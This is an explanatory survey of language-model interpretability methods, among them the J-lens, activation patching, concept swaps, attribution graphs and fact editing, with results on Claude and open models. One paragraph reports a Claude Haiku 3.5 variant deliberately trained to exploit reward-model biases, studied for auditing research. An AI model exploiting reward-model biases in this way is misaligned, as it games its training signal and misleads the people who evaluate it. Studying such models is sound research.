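
lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*(ℓ) · *h*))

where softmax turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. If *J*(ℓ) is replaced by a matrix that leaves every vector unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens.

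Averaging across contexts keeps the effect a representation generally has on what the model says and dilutes effects specific to one passage. For example, strengthening the representation of a spider might make "eight" more likely in a question about legs and "bite" more likely in a story about a hospital, but it should make "spider" more likely across many contexts.

Including later positions matters because a model often retrieves a fact well before using it. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, written by an outside researcher at Anthropic's request, illustrates this with "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Models tend to retrieve "basketball" at "Jordan", along with other facts such as "Chicago", although none of these words is likely to come next. A lens that considers only the next token is therefore unlikely to list them. When Anthropic's researchers restricted the J-lens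 to the current position, it did only slightly better than the logit lens.

The reviewer also explains why a Jacobian should not skip ahead as the tuned lens does. The tuned lens learns correlations between activations and outputs, including outputs that later layers have yet to compute. A Jacobian measures the effect of a tiny change in the activations, one too small to trigger that later computation.

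In a simplified network, *x* is the strength of "spider" at some layer, and is 0 in half of all texts and 1 in the other half. Later layers copy *x* into the score for "spider" and add 10 to the score for "eight" whenever *x* exceeds 0.5. A straight line fitted to these texts has a slope of 1 for "spider" and 10 for "eight", so a lens that uses fitted lines lists "eight" first. Nudging *x* from 1 to 1.01 raises "spider" by 0.01 and leaves "eight" unchanged, so a lens that uses nudges lists "spider". Real layers are much more complicated, but the comparisons showed the same tendency.

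Those comparisons used six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The J-lens ranked the right concept higher than the other lenses did on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was small on multi-hop questions and association prompts, and large on the rest. The tuned lens found almost none of these concepts on two sets, in which the next token was a full stop or a line break. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, which fits its purpose of showing intermediate steps, since a lens that always showed the coming output would hide them.

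### 21, 42, 49

The clearest example of successive conclusions inside a single pass comes from arithmetic. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which requires adding 4 and 17 to get 21, doubling that to get 42, and adding 7 to get 49. The model correctly answered 49, and neither 21 nor 42 appeared in the prompt or the reply.

The researchers applied the J-lens at the last token and tracked the ranks of 21, 42 and 49 through the network. They read 25 evenly spaced layers, numbered from 0 to 100 so that each layer number is a percentage of the total depth. All three numbers were absent for about the first third of the network, then began to rise together. They separated around layer 71, with 21 reaching the top of the list first, 42 about eight points later, and 49 in the last layers.

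This is the order the calculation requires, and in patching experiments, the same depths mattered for the answer. The reviewer found the result particularly convincing, but noted that the researchers had skipped layers between readings, so the boundaries may be less sharp than they look. A gap of eight points spans only about two readings. The appearance of 49 in the last layers is also weaker evidence than the other two, because any working lens should show the model's output there.

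The result has not yet been replicated in another model. The reviewer and two junior colleagues, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built a J-lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B and could not reproduce the arithmetic or poetry findings. They suggested that the model might be too weak or that they might have made a mistake. They did reproduce the results on multilingual prompts and misspelled words.

### The J-space and its limits

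The J-lens gives each token its own direction at every layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so some mixture of these directions can produce practically any activation. To get a meaningful subset, the researchers allow only mixtures of a few directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. The J-space is the set of activations these mixtures can produce. The J-space part of an activation is the closest such mixture, and the remainder lies outside the J-space.

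In the middle layers, about 25 directions were typically active above chance. Together they never accounted for more than a tenth of the variation in activations, so by this measure the lens misses most of what the network represents there. Still, swapping one concept for another within the small part it captures often changes the model's answer.

Twenty-five active directions may represent fewer than twenty-five separate ideas, because a cluster of related words may stand for one general idea. When Sonnet 4.5 had read only the word "shark" in a list, its lens readings already included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". In long lists of animals, nearly every animal on the list appeared in the readings within the first few items, including animals the model had not read yet. In lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were present at any point. The presence of "whale"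 is therefore poor evidence that the model has inferred anything about whales.

The lens also has no single direction for a concept that takes more than one token. It can show "blackmail" only as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". For a model that splits numbers into digits, it would have no direction for 21. So the concepts it can show depend partly on the model's vocabulary. Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that hold a whole phrase. Blank, Bhatia and the reviewer found tokens meaning "what does this mean" in the lens's readings of Qwen after ambiguous sentences, crossword clues and lines of verse. They consider the finding preliminary.

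An extension called the template lens covers about 12,700 common words of any length. For each word, the researchers average the model's activations at the ends of passages that lead up to it and compare that average with those for other words. The template lens can read "blackmail" as a whole word. But like the tuned lens, it learns from what accompanies a word and sometimes shows the final answer instead of an intermediate conclusion.

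Even a perfect word list would leave out how the concepts relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a question about a spider's legs or to a story about eight people running from a spider. Some readings also make no sense. Most readings from roughly the first third of the network are noise, and the researchers do not know whether those layers hold nothing the model could put into words or hold something the J-lens fails to read.

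A model can also use information without that information entering the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage with fixed-width lines to continue. It broke its lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length, yet no numbers appeared in the lens. When they asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at twenty positions in the same kind of text. A model may therefore have drawn a conclusion even when none appears in the lens.

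### The comparison with a global workspace

According to global workspace theory, from neuroscience, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, mostly unconsciously. A piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read from. The workspace has room for only a little information at a time, and people can report what is in it, deliberately keep it in mind and reason with it.

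The line-width result fits this picture, since the count stayed out of the J-space until the model needed to report it. Other results concern deliberate control. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" in successively later layers, followed by the rest of "crookedly". When a model was told to ignore a topic, the topic appeared less often than when the model was told to concentrate on it, but more often than when the topic wasn't mentioned at all. People have similar trouble when they try not to think of something.

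According to the theory, activity in the brain circulates in loops, but a standard transformer's forward pass moves through the layers once. The researchers also did not find separate specialised modules of the kind the theory describes, and they take no position on whether language models have experiences. *J-Space*, a tutorial that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the findings neither demonstrate subjective experience in Claude nor rule it out.

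Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, think that being conscious of something consists entirely of that thing entering the workspace, so a machine could be conscious. It would need to make selected information available for flexible use, and to gather information about itself and use it in reasoning. The Anthropic experiments bear mainly on the first ability, although words such as "thinking" and "focused" sometimes, though not usually, appear in the lens alongside the content of a task.

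The reviewer was persuaded that models store intermediate results in some shared working memory, but declined to judge whether that memory amounts to a global workspace. The answer makes little difference to locating inferences.

### Which layer to read, and which layer to aim at

The formula for the J-lens maps each activation to the final layer, but that layer is specialised for fine-tuning next-token probabilities, and including it sometimes adds meaningless words to the readings. The default lens for Sonnet 4.5 therefore maps to the second-to-last layer, as does the lens the reviewer's team built for Qwen. In Anthropic's tests, this change slightly improved how well the lens found intermediate concepts, so it does not overturn the main results, but it matters more to anyone who rebuilds the lens from the formula alone.

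Mistakes in building a lens are easy to miss. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, which presents a set of lenses for an open model, reports four wrong attempts that all gave plausible readings. One recorded the vector as it entered a layer rather than as it left, which produced a lens for the neighbouring layer. That lens matched a published one with a similarity of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match, and the difference looked like noise. An error of one layer hardly affects what a lens finds, but it does affect claims about where the network draws an inference.

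Choosing the starting layer is harder because concepts rarely appear all at once. In the arithmetic example, 21, 42 and 49 started to rise in the ranking at about the same depth but reached first place at different depths. The three conclusions therefore appear together if each is dated from its first rise and in sequence if each is dated from when it reached first place, and both descriptions of the readings are accurate.

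Anthropic's researchers measured how gradual this process is by giving Sonnet 4.5 blends of two country names. They completed sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a blend made by mixing the vectors that enter the first layer. They varied the proportions and measured how close the activation at each layer was to the activation for either country alone. In early layers, the activation shifted in proportion to the blend, so a 30% share of one country moved it roughly 30% of the way towards that country's activation. From about layer 38, it was nearly always close to one country or the other and flipped between them at a threshold. Most of this sharpening happened between layers 21 and 42. Halfway through the network, the J-space part had clearly settled on one country in most trials, while the rest of the activation was often still in between.

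So even recognizing a single country was spread over about a fifth of the network, and different parts of the same activation settled at different depths. The country was practically given in the input. An inferred concept such as Stevie Wonder may take longer to form, since the model has to retrieve it first.

Different layers sometimes hold different conclusions about the same thing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One such bias favoured recipes with chocolate. An autoencoder trained on activations from just before the network's midpoint produced text about reward-model bias in general. Another, trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through, produced text about particular biases but not the general idea. Someone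 reading only the later layer would have missed the explanation for the behaviour.

Reading every layer to remedy this brings back the problem of multiple comparisons, since the top ten words at 25 layers and 12 positions come to 3,000 words for one short prompt. Pooling layers also raises the number of words counted as present. In the lists of unrelated words, about six words appeared somewhere in the middle layers, but only one or two appeared at any single layer. The reviewer expects many false positives from the J-lens and recommends it for generating hypotheses rather than confirming them. A claim about where a conclusion forms is therefore more informative if it gives a range of layers and the criterion for "formed", both chosen before looking at the readings.

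### Directions and single neurons

All these tools read whole activations, in which a concept is a direction spread over many numbers. Reading individual neurons would be simpler if each stood for something recognisable. Superposition is one reason to doubt that most do, and Anthropic's researchers found another in the weights of Sonnet 4.5. They measured how strongly each layer's MLP responds to a given direction, compared with a random direction of the same length. In the middle layers, the response to J-lens directions rose to about ten times the random level. The response to the directions that single neurons write into the residual stream stayed close to the random level in every layer.

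Neurons seem to take part in reading the shared directions. The researchers sorted the components of a sparse autoencoder into six equal groups by how closely they matched the J-space, then found which component each neuron's input weights resembled most. If these matches were spread evenly, each group would account for about 17% of neurons. The share matching the group closest to the J-space peaked at 42% in the early middle layers, where the furthest group accounted for 6%.

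This suggests that a single neuron usually writes too small a piece of a concept for later layers to respond to it strongly on its own. The test measured how strongly the network responds, so it doesn't settle whether people can interpret single neurons. It also fed each direction into the MLP alone, whereas in a real forward pass the response depends on everything else in the activation.

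## Testing whether the model uses what is read

When a lens lists "spider", the activation contains information about spiders, but the model's answer may not depend on it. To test this, researchers change the activation during a forward pass and check whether the answer changes as it should if the model made the supposed inference. A change in the answer isn't enough by itself, because almost any large disturbance will cause one. If a model infers "spider" to work out how many legs an animal has, replacing "spider" with "ant" should change the answer from 8 to 6, not to 7 or nonsense.

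### Activation patching

The most common intervention is patching, which copies an activation from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". A researcher pairs this with a similar prompt that has a different answer, such as "The Louvre is in", and runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher saves its activations.
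2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Louvre is in", which gives a baseline.
3. In the patched run, the model processes "The Louvre is in" again, but the researcher overwrites the activation at one layer and one token position with the saved one. The remaining layers continue from there.

If the output moves from Paris towards Rome, the copied activation contained something that matters for the answer. Repeating the third run for every layer and position maps where that information is.

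To put a number on each point of the map, let Δ be the model's score for "Rome" minus its score for "Paris". *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters in words, uses this formula for the effect of the activation at layer ℓ and position *t*:

effect(ℓ, *t*) = (Δpatched − Δcorrupted) / (Δclean − Δcorrupted)

An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. If Δ is 6 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 3.5 in the patched run, the effect is 7.5/10, or 0.75.

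The map depends on the choice of corrupted prompt. Comparing the Colosseum with the Louvre finds activations that carry the landmark's identity. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" finds those that determine which fact the model retrieves. Each comparison excludes whatever the two prompts share, such as being in English. Ablation lacks this control because setting an activation to zero removes everything in it.

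The three runs above restore a clean activation in a corrupted run. If the clean answer returns, the activation was sufficient to restore it. Researchers can also copy a corrupted activation into a clean run. If the answer breaks, the activation was necessary. The two tests can disagree. For example, the clean prompt might be "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", with the answer Lula, and the corrupted prompt "The father of the singer of 'Thriller' is". If one activation carries the singer and another carries the family relation, restoring only the singer would lead to Stevie Wonder's father, and restoring only the relation would lead to Michael Jackson's mother. Neither patch restores the answer Lula, so restoring one activation at a time identifies neither activation. Corrupting either one in the clean run loses that answer, so corrupting identifies both. Conversely, when activations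 are duplicates, as in the toy system with two copies of its input, corrupting one changes nothing, while restoring either may be enough.

Restoring is also a poor way to find where a conclusion was computed, because a clean activation from a late layer already contains the results of all the clean layers before it. At the last position of the last layer, the effect is always 1 because the model computes its output from that vector alone. A high value there shows only that the answer is present by that point. The effect is informative where it moves from one position to another or first appears at a new one.

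Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to score patches by differences between logits, the raw token scores, rather than by probabilities. Each component adds its output to the residual stream and so adds a roughly fixed amount to the logits, but the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Logit differences can also mislead, because the corrupted model is usually confident of the wrong answer. A patch that merely damages the model therefore lowers the logit for Paris and seems to favour Rome. Looking at the two logits separately shows when this has happened.

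Some components lower the score of the correct answer, so corrupting them improves performance. An analysis that finds half of the helpful components and none of these harmful ones can seem to explain all of the model's performance. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, found that changing the score or the method of corruption can change the conclusions. It recommends swapping words in the prompt rather than adding random noise to their vectors, because noise may put the model into states it never enters in normal use.

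### Replacing the spider with an ant

Patching copies a whole activation from one prompt to another, so it carries over every difference between them. The J-lens allows a narrower change because it gives each word its own direction at every layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses these directions to swap one concept for another while leaving the rest of the activation unchanged.

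Their main example is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens lists "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Let *v*ₛ be the lens direction for "spider" and *v*ₐ the direction for "ant". The researchers measure how much of each the activation *h* contains, *c*ₛ and *c*ₐ, and exchange the two amounts:

*h*′ = *h* + (*c*ₛ − *c*ₐ)(*v*ₐ − *v*ₛ)

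If the activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the swap removes 4 units of "spider" and adds 4 of "ant". Anything at right angles to the two directions stays the same. When the researchers apply the swap at every token position and let the forward pass continue, the model's top answer changes from 8 to 6.

The same method works on a word the model plans in advance. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight". At the start of the second line the lens already showed "fight". Swapping it for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned rhyme also influenced the word before it.

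In a systematic test on 50 two-hop questions, the researchers replaced each intermediate concept with a random one of the same kind. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's first choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These are strong results because random damage would rarely produce that specific answer. In the remaining trials, the model may have reached its answer by another route, or the lens direction may have matched the model's representation too poorly.

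A swap could also succeed because the direction for the intermediate concept contains some of the answer. If the direction for "spider" contained a little of "8", and the direction for "ant" a little of "6", swapping the animals would swap the answers directly. The researchers therefore compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer, starting at different depths. If the intermediate swap worked only because the direction contained the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. But the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth.

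Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind interpretability team and wrote *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, considered a subtler alternative. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general notion of Frenchness with that of a capital city and arrive at Paris, without identifying France as a separate step. Swapping France and swapping Paris should then be about equally effective, since each would mostly be a swap of Frenchness. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the intermediate concept was much more effective than swapping the answer, which counts against this explanation. In the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, however, Nanda found some prompts on which the two swaps worked about equally well, so it is less certain that the model makes a two-step inference on those prompts.

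Nanda found another experiment harder to dismiss. The prompt contained a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, a statement that the latest outcome had made the model happy or sad, and an instruction to consider whether to repeat the choice or switch. The model could reply with only one letter. At the prompt's final full stop, the lens showed words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one, although both versions mentioned both strategies. Swapping these representations flipped the letter in both directions. The model seems to have selected a strategy at the full stop and then computed the letter from it.

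### The part inside the J-space

The J-space part of an activation accounts for at most a tenth of its variance, so the rest might also carry the concept and account for most of the concept's effect. To test this, the researchers built a direction for each intermediate without using the lens. For China, they averaged the activations from prompts that hint at China in different ways and ask different things about it, then subtracted the average over all the intermediates. They split this direction into a remainder and a J-space part, which was a mixture of 25 lens directions and accounted for roughly 10–15% of the direction's variance.

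Across 90 two-hop prompts, swapping only the J-space parts produced the answer that fitted the replacement in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainders did so in 28%. When the researchers held the J-space part of the intermediate at its original value throughout the pass, the success rate for the remainders fell to 6%. So the remainders influenced the answer mostly indirectly, by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space.

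The model also seems to use the same J-space representation for several purposes. The researchers made the same swap, replacing France with China in J-space, for "the capital of France is", "most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of", and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. They repeated this with countries, months, animals and number words, using four questions per category and twelve swaps per question. Only 76 of the 192 swaps made the answer for the swapped-in word the model's first choice. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101.

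Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens before the swap. Countries were the most strongly present and the easiest to swap, while number words were the most weakly present and the hardest to swap. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or its representation of a number may not line up with the direction for the number word. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Nanda adds that imprecise lens directions are a bigger problem for interventions than for reading. A swap along an imprecise direction removes only part of the concept, and strengthening the swap also amplifies whatever else the direction contains.

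### Flexible and automatic tasks

A concept may be necessary for one task and irrelevant to another, even when the lens shows it equally often in both. The researchers demonstrated this with eight short passages whose language was obvious but never named. They asked different questions about each passage. Each time, they swapped the lens direction for the passage's language with the direction for another language, such as Spanish for French, across the words of the question.

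| Task | Result without the swap | Result with the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Say "hello" in that language | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect a French sentence inserted into the passage | Detected | Detected |

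On the first four tasks, the answer changed to match the swap almost every time. The answers on the last two were largely unaffected, although "Spanish" appeared in the lens about as often. The model must know the language to continue the text, but it does not seem to get this knowledge from the representation that the lens reads. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, write that swapping contents in this way "remains a dream for neuroscientists". They note that the swap affected only the non-routine tasks, as global workspace theory predicts.

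The result for continuing the passage may be weak because the swap covered only the question, so the model could still have drawn on unaltered activations at the positions of the passage. The experiment with fixed-width lines avoids this problem. There the researchers swapped at every position, mapping any number in the forties to the corresponding number in the sixties. The model then answered 65 instead of 46 when asked for the length of a line, and S instead of F when asked for the first letter of that number. When it continued the text, it broke the line in the same place as before. This last result adds little to the earlier finding that the lens shows no numbers while the model continues the text, since the swap then had almost nothing to exchange.

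The researchers also removed the J-space contents wholesale. At each position, over a band of layers, they deleted the activation's component along each of the ten most active lens directions. They did not delete directions for words among the ten most likely next tokens, since that could simply prevent the model from saying its answer. Deletion over the widest band of layers reduced Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-hop questions from close to 100% to nearly zero. The model's predictions of ordinary text changed much less, and those that did change often became generic. One of the changed predictions had depended on working out the nationality of the botanist behind a species name.

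In tests on fourteen tasks, even the heaviest ablation hardly affected the model's ability to judge whether a review is positive or a sentence is grammatical, find an answer in a passage, or answer multiple-choice questions. It reduced performance on analogies, translation, summarising, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets to well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on school mathematics problems fell far less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once. This fits the idea that written steps take over the job of holding intermediate results.

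The researchers describe tasks the model can still do after the ablation as automatic and the others as flexible, but they say they cannot yet predict whether a given task will need the J-space. The ablation lowered performance on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, but not on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that also relies heavily on recall. Choosing among printed options may need less of the J-space than producing an answer without them.

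### Attribution graphs

A swap can show that an answer depends on a concept, but not what produced the concept or which later steps use it. Researchers use attribution graphs to try to trace the whole path from prompt to answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, beginning with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers Austin, and the unstated intermediate step is Texas.

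The method works on a stand-in for the original model, called a replacement model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build one from a large set of artificial units, called features. The features are trained to reproduce the outputs of the original model's MLPs, with only a few active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Because most features are inactive at any moment, many respond to something recognisable, such as Texas. The version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token.

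For a given prompt, the researchers keep the original model's attention patterns, which determine where each position gets its information from, and add corrections for whatever the features fail to reproduce. The effect of one feature on another is then a simple product:

effect of *s* on *t* = (activation of *s*) × (weight from *s* to *t*)

If a Texas feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it contributes 1.5 to the Austin feature's input. A feature's total input is the sum of these contributions. The attribution graph shows features as points and contributions as arrows. It can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so the researchers remove the weaker ones and group similar features by hand.

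In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The Texas features combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". Another path runs from Dallas to "Austin" without going through Texas. The model therefore seems to use both the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

A graph of a stand-in is only a hypothesis about the original model, so Lindsey and colleagues intervened in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals, but barely affected the features for saying a capital. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for saying a capital and left the Texas features largely intact. In the most direct test, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered Sacramento.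 Replacements that were not US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because they fit less naturally into this route.

Changes in the answer are better evidence here than changes in the features. During an intervention, the researchers hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects on earlier features agree with the graph automatically.

Graphs this clear are the exception. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Even those graphs cover only a small part of what the model does. Ameisen and colleagues ran tests on a smaller 18-layer model. On tokens that the original model predicted correctly with at most 80% confidence, the replacement model without corrections made the same prediction half the time. The strength of a connection in the graph correlated at 0.72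 with the measured effect of ablating one feature on another, which is good but far from exact. When the researchers disturbed the replacement model and the original in the same way, the results were similar one layer later but drifted further apart with each further layer.

The graph's biggest omission is attention. The graph records what information moved between positions, but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in which year World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A to C. The graph traced the answer "B" to features that mark the token after "(B)", but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. The corrections leave further gaps, because they have no inputs and no readable meaning. When a request for malware used scrambled spelling, almost everything at the request's positions was a correction, and nobody could trace what had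 triggered the refusal.

The design also makes the graphs unreliable for identifying the layer where a computation happens. One feature can contribute to many later layers, so it can represent a process that the original model spreads across them. With the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a replacement model built separately for each layer showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the usual kind put them all in layer 1. The usual kind also hid a loop-like sequence in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other from layer to layer. An attribution graph can therefore show the order of two inferences without showing which layers they happened in.

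### When other components compensate

Ablation can understate a component's role because other components take over its work. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer during factual recall, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious explanation for the compensation.

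In a well-studied case, the model reads that John and Mary went to a shop and has to name the person John gave some milk to. Certain attention heads copy "Mary" to the end of the prompt. If researchers ablate these heads, others that normally do little start copying the name instead, so the original heads look less important than they are. A researcher who studies the damaged model may also mistake the backup heads for part of the normal mechanism.

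The compensation is incomplete, however. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 70% from the Hydra work. If a head normally adds 2 to the score of the right answer, its backups would then add 1.4 after its removal, and the ablation would show a loss of 0.6, which is usually still visible. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured compensation for individual attention heads in the small model Pythia-1B, on a million tokens of text. The researchers compared each head's direct contribution to the output with the change in the output after they replaced the head's activity. For many heads in later layers, the output changed less than the contribution would suggest, so something had compensated, though never perfectly.

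Self-repair therefore casts more doubt on findings that a component is irrelevant than on findings that it matters. A swap is less vulnerable because it inserts a wrong value that should lead to a particular wrong answer. A backup that restored "spider" would make the swap fail, but it would not make the model answer 6. The J-lens swaps also guard against restoration because the researchers apply them at every position over a range of layers. If one layer writes "spider" back, the next swap replaces it again.

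### Locating a fact and editing it

Another objection comes from attempts to change what models know. ROME, a method from 2022, rewrites a single fact by altering the weights of one MLP. Its inventors chose the layer with causal tracing, an early form of patching. Causal tracing adds random noise to the vectors for the subject of a sentence, restores activations one place at a time and measures how far the probability of the right answer recovers. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 with noise. The places where restoring activations raises it again supposedly hold the fact, so they seemed the natural places to edit.

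In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing a fact to a layer predicts how well editing that layer changes the fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and edited each one at several layers. At layer 6, the method's default, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing placed there more strongly, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet editing somewhere between layers 4 and 9 still changed them. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

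Those figures slightly exaggerate the failure, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The random noise used in tracing was not the cause, since they got the same result when they located facts by setting activations to zero. Later work has largely abandoned random noise, partly because a model can sometimes recover the right answer if the noise is slightly weaker.

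They concluded that tracing and editing test different things. Tracing shows where information is present as the model processes a prompt. An edit needs only a place from which new information can override the old, and many places will work because the residual stream keeps adding up contributions from the layers. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made. The experiments used short English prompts and two models, the larger of which was GPT-J, and nobody has shown that the conclusion holds for larger models or for knowledge other than simple facts.

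The objection applies less to interventions on activations. In the J-lens experiments with countries, months, animals and numbers, how strongly a concept was present before the swap predicted whether the swap would succeed. The comparison is loose, because that result concerns differences between concepts, while Hase and colleagues compared facts at a given layer. But a swap changes the information the model is using in that run, whereas a weight edit changes how the model responds to every later prompt.

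## In which layers and positions facts are combined

Most studies of questions that chain several facts support a hop-by-hop account, in which earlier layers find the bridge entity and later layers use it to look up the second fact. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, describes this as "an internal chain-of-thought spread across their depth". Work from this year suggests that the order is less strict and partly depends on how researchers measure it.

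### Early layers for the first fact, later layers for the second

Much of the evidence comes from Biran and colleagues, who built 82,020 two-hop questions like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They tested six open models, each on a few hundred questions that it had answered correctly. At every layer, they used Patchscopes to check whether the position of "Imagine" represented the bridge entity and whether the last position represented the answer. They also looked for the layer at which information about the bridge reached the last position, partly by blocking attention between the two positions, seven layers at a time, and checking whether the answer changed. The table gives the average layer at which each event first showed up in four of the models.

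| Model | Layers | Bridge readable at the subject | Information reaches the last position | Answer readable at the last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 11.2 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 15.5 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.1 | 30.7 |

The order fits the account in all four models, but the columns average over different questions. In LLaMA 3 8B, for example, Patchscopes recovered the bridge at the subject in 46% of cases and the answer at the last position in 74%. If the bridge moves to the last position and the model looks up the second fact there, the bridge should become readable at that position before the answer does. In three of the six models in the same study, however, the bridge became readable after the answer on average. In LLaMA 3 70B, the average layer was 35.2 for the bridge and 30.7 for the answer.

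Biran and colleagues suspected that models fail on two-hop questions when they find the bridge too late, in layers that no longer hold the second fact. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge appeared at layer 11.9 when the model answered wrongly and at layer 8.9 when it answered correctly. But in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier for wrong answers. Back-patching, which copies a late activation into an earlier layer, gave stronger support for the hypothesis, since it could correct up to 66% of failures with the best choice of layers.

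A small network trained from scratch shows why later layers might lack a fact that the model otherwise has. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, 2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts about arbitrary symbols. Every fact appeared on its own in training, but only some also appeared in two-hop questions. The network learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in two-hop questions during training, even when the first had not. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, the network never learned to use it as a second step, however long training continued.

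The bridge entity was clearly readable by layer 5, and the answer started to become readable only after that. When the network answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers find the answer by layer 5 and the upper layers only convert it into an output. Zhang and colleagues could reproduce that conversion almost perfectly with a single matrix. Training therefore did not push the upper layers to store the fact itself, so they could not look it up when the lower layers supplied a bridge entity. Training the upper layers on the missing facts, presented as vectors rather than symbols, substantially improved the results. So did a looped design in which the upper four layers use the same weights as the lower four.

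Large models learn from messier text, so the gap between their layers is probably less clear-cut. But Yang and colleagues found a result consistent with such a gap in LLaMA-2, where larger models recalled the bridge entity more reliably but were no better at using it.

### Word order changes the position

In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", both relations come before "Imagine", so the model can compute the performer at that position. In "Mozart's mother's spouse is", "Mozart" comes first, so the activation at that position is the same whether the next word is "mother" or "father".

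In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) studied this second word order in the 32-layer LLaMA 2 7B. They began with 889 single-fact questions such as "Mozart's mother is" and measured how much each neuron, at each layer and position, raised the score of the right answer. They distinguished four stages. At the name, MLP neurons first enrich the representation of Mozart, and attention then extracts attributes that include both Maria (the mother) and Leopold (the father). At the relation word and the last position, MLP neurons enrich the representation again, now including the relation, and attention and MLP neurons together extract the one attribute that fits. The first two stages rely mostly on layers 7–20 and the last two on layers 20–31.

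A two-hop question needs this sequence twice, and the model does not have enough layers for that. Yu and colleagues tested 568 questions in which all three entities were people. The model gave the right answer ("Maria" in the Mozart example) in 52.3% of cases and the bridge entity ("Leopold") in 42.4%. In another 5.3%, it skipped the first relation, which in the Mozart example means naming Mozart's own spouse, Constanze.

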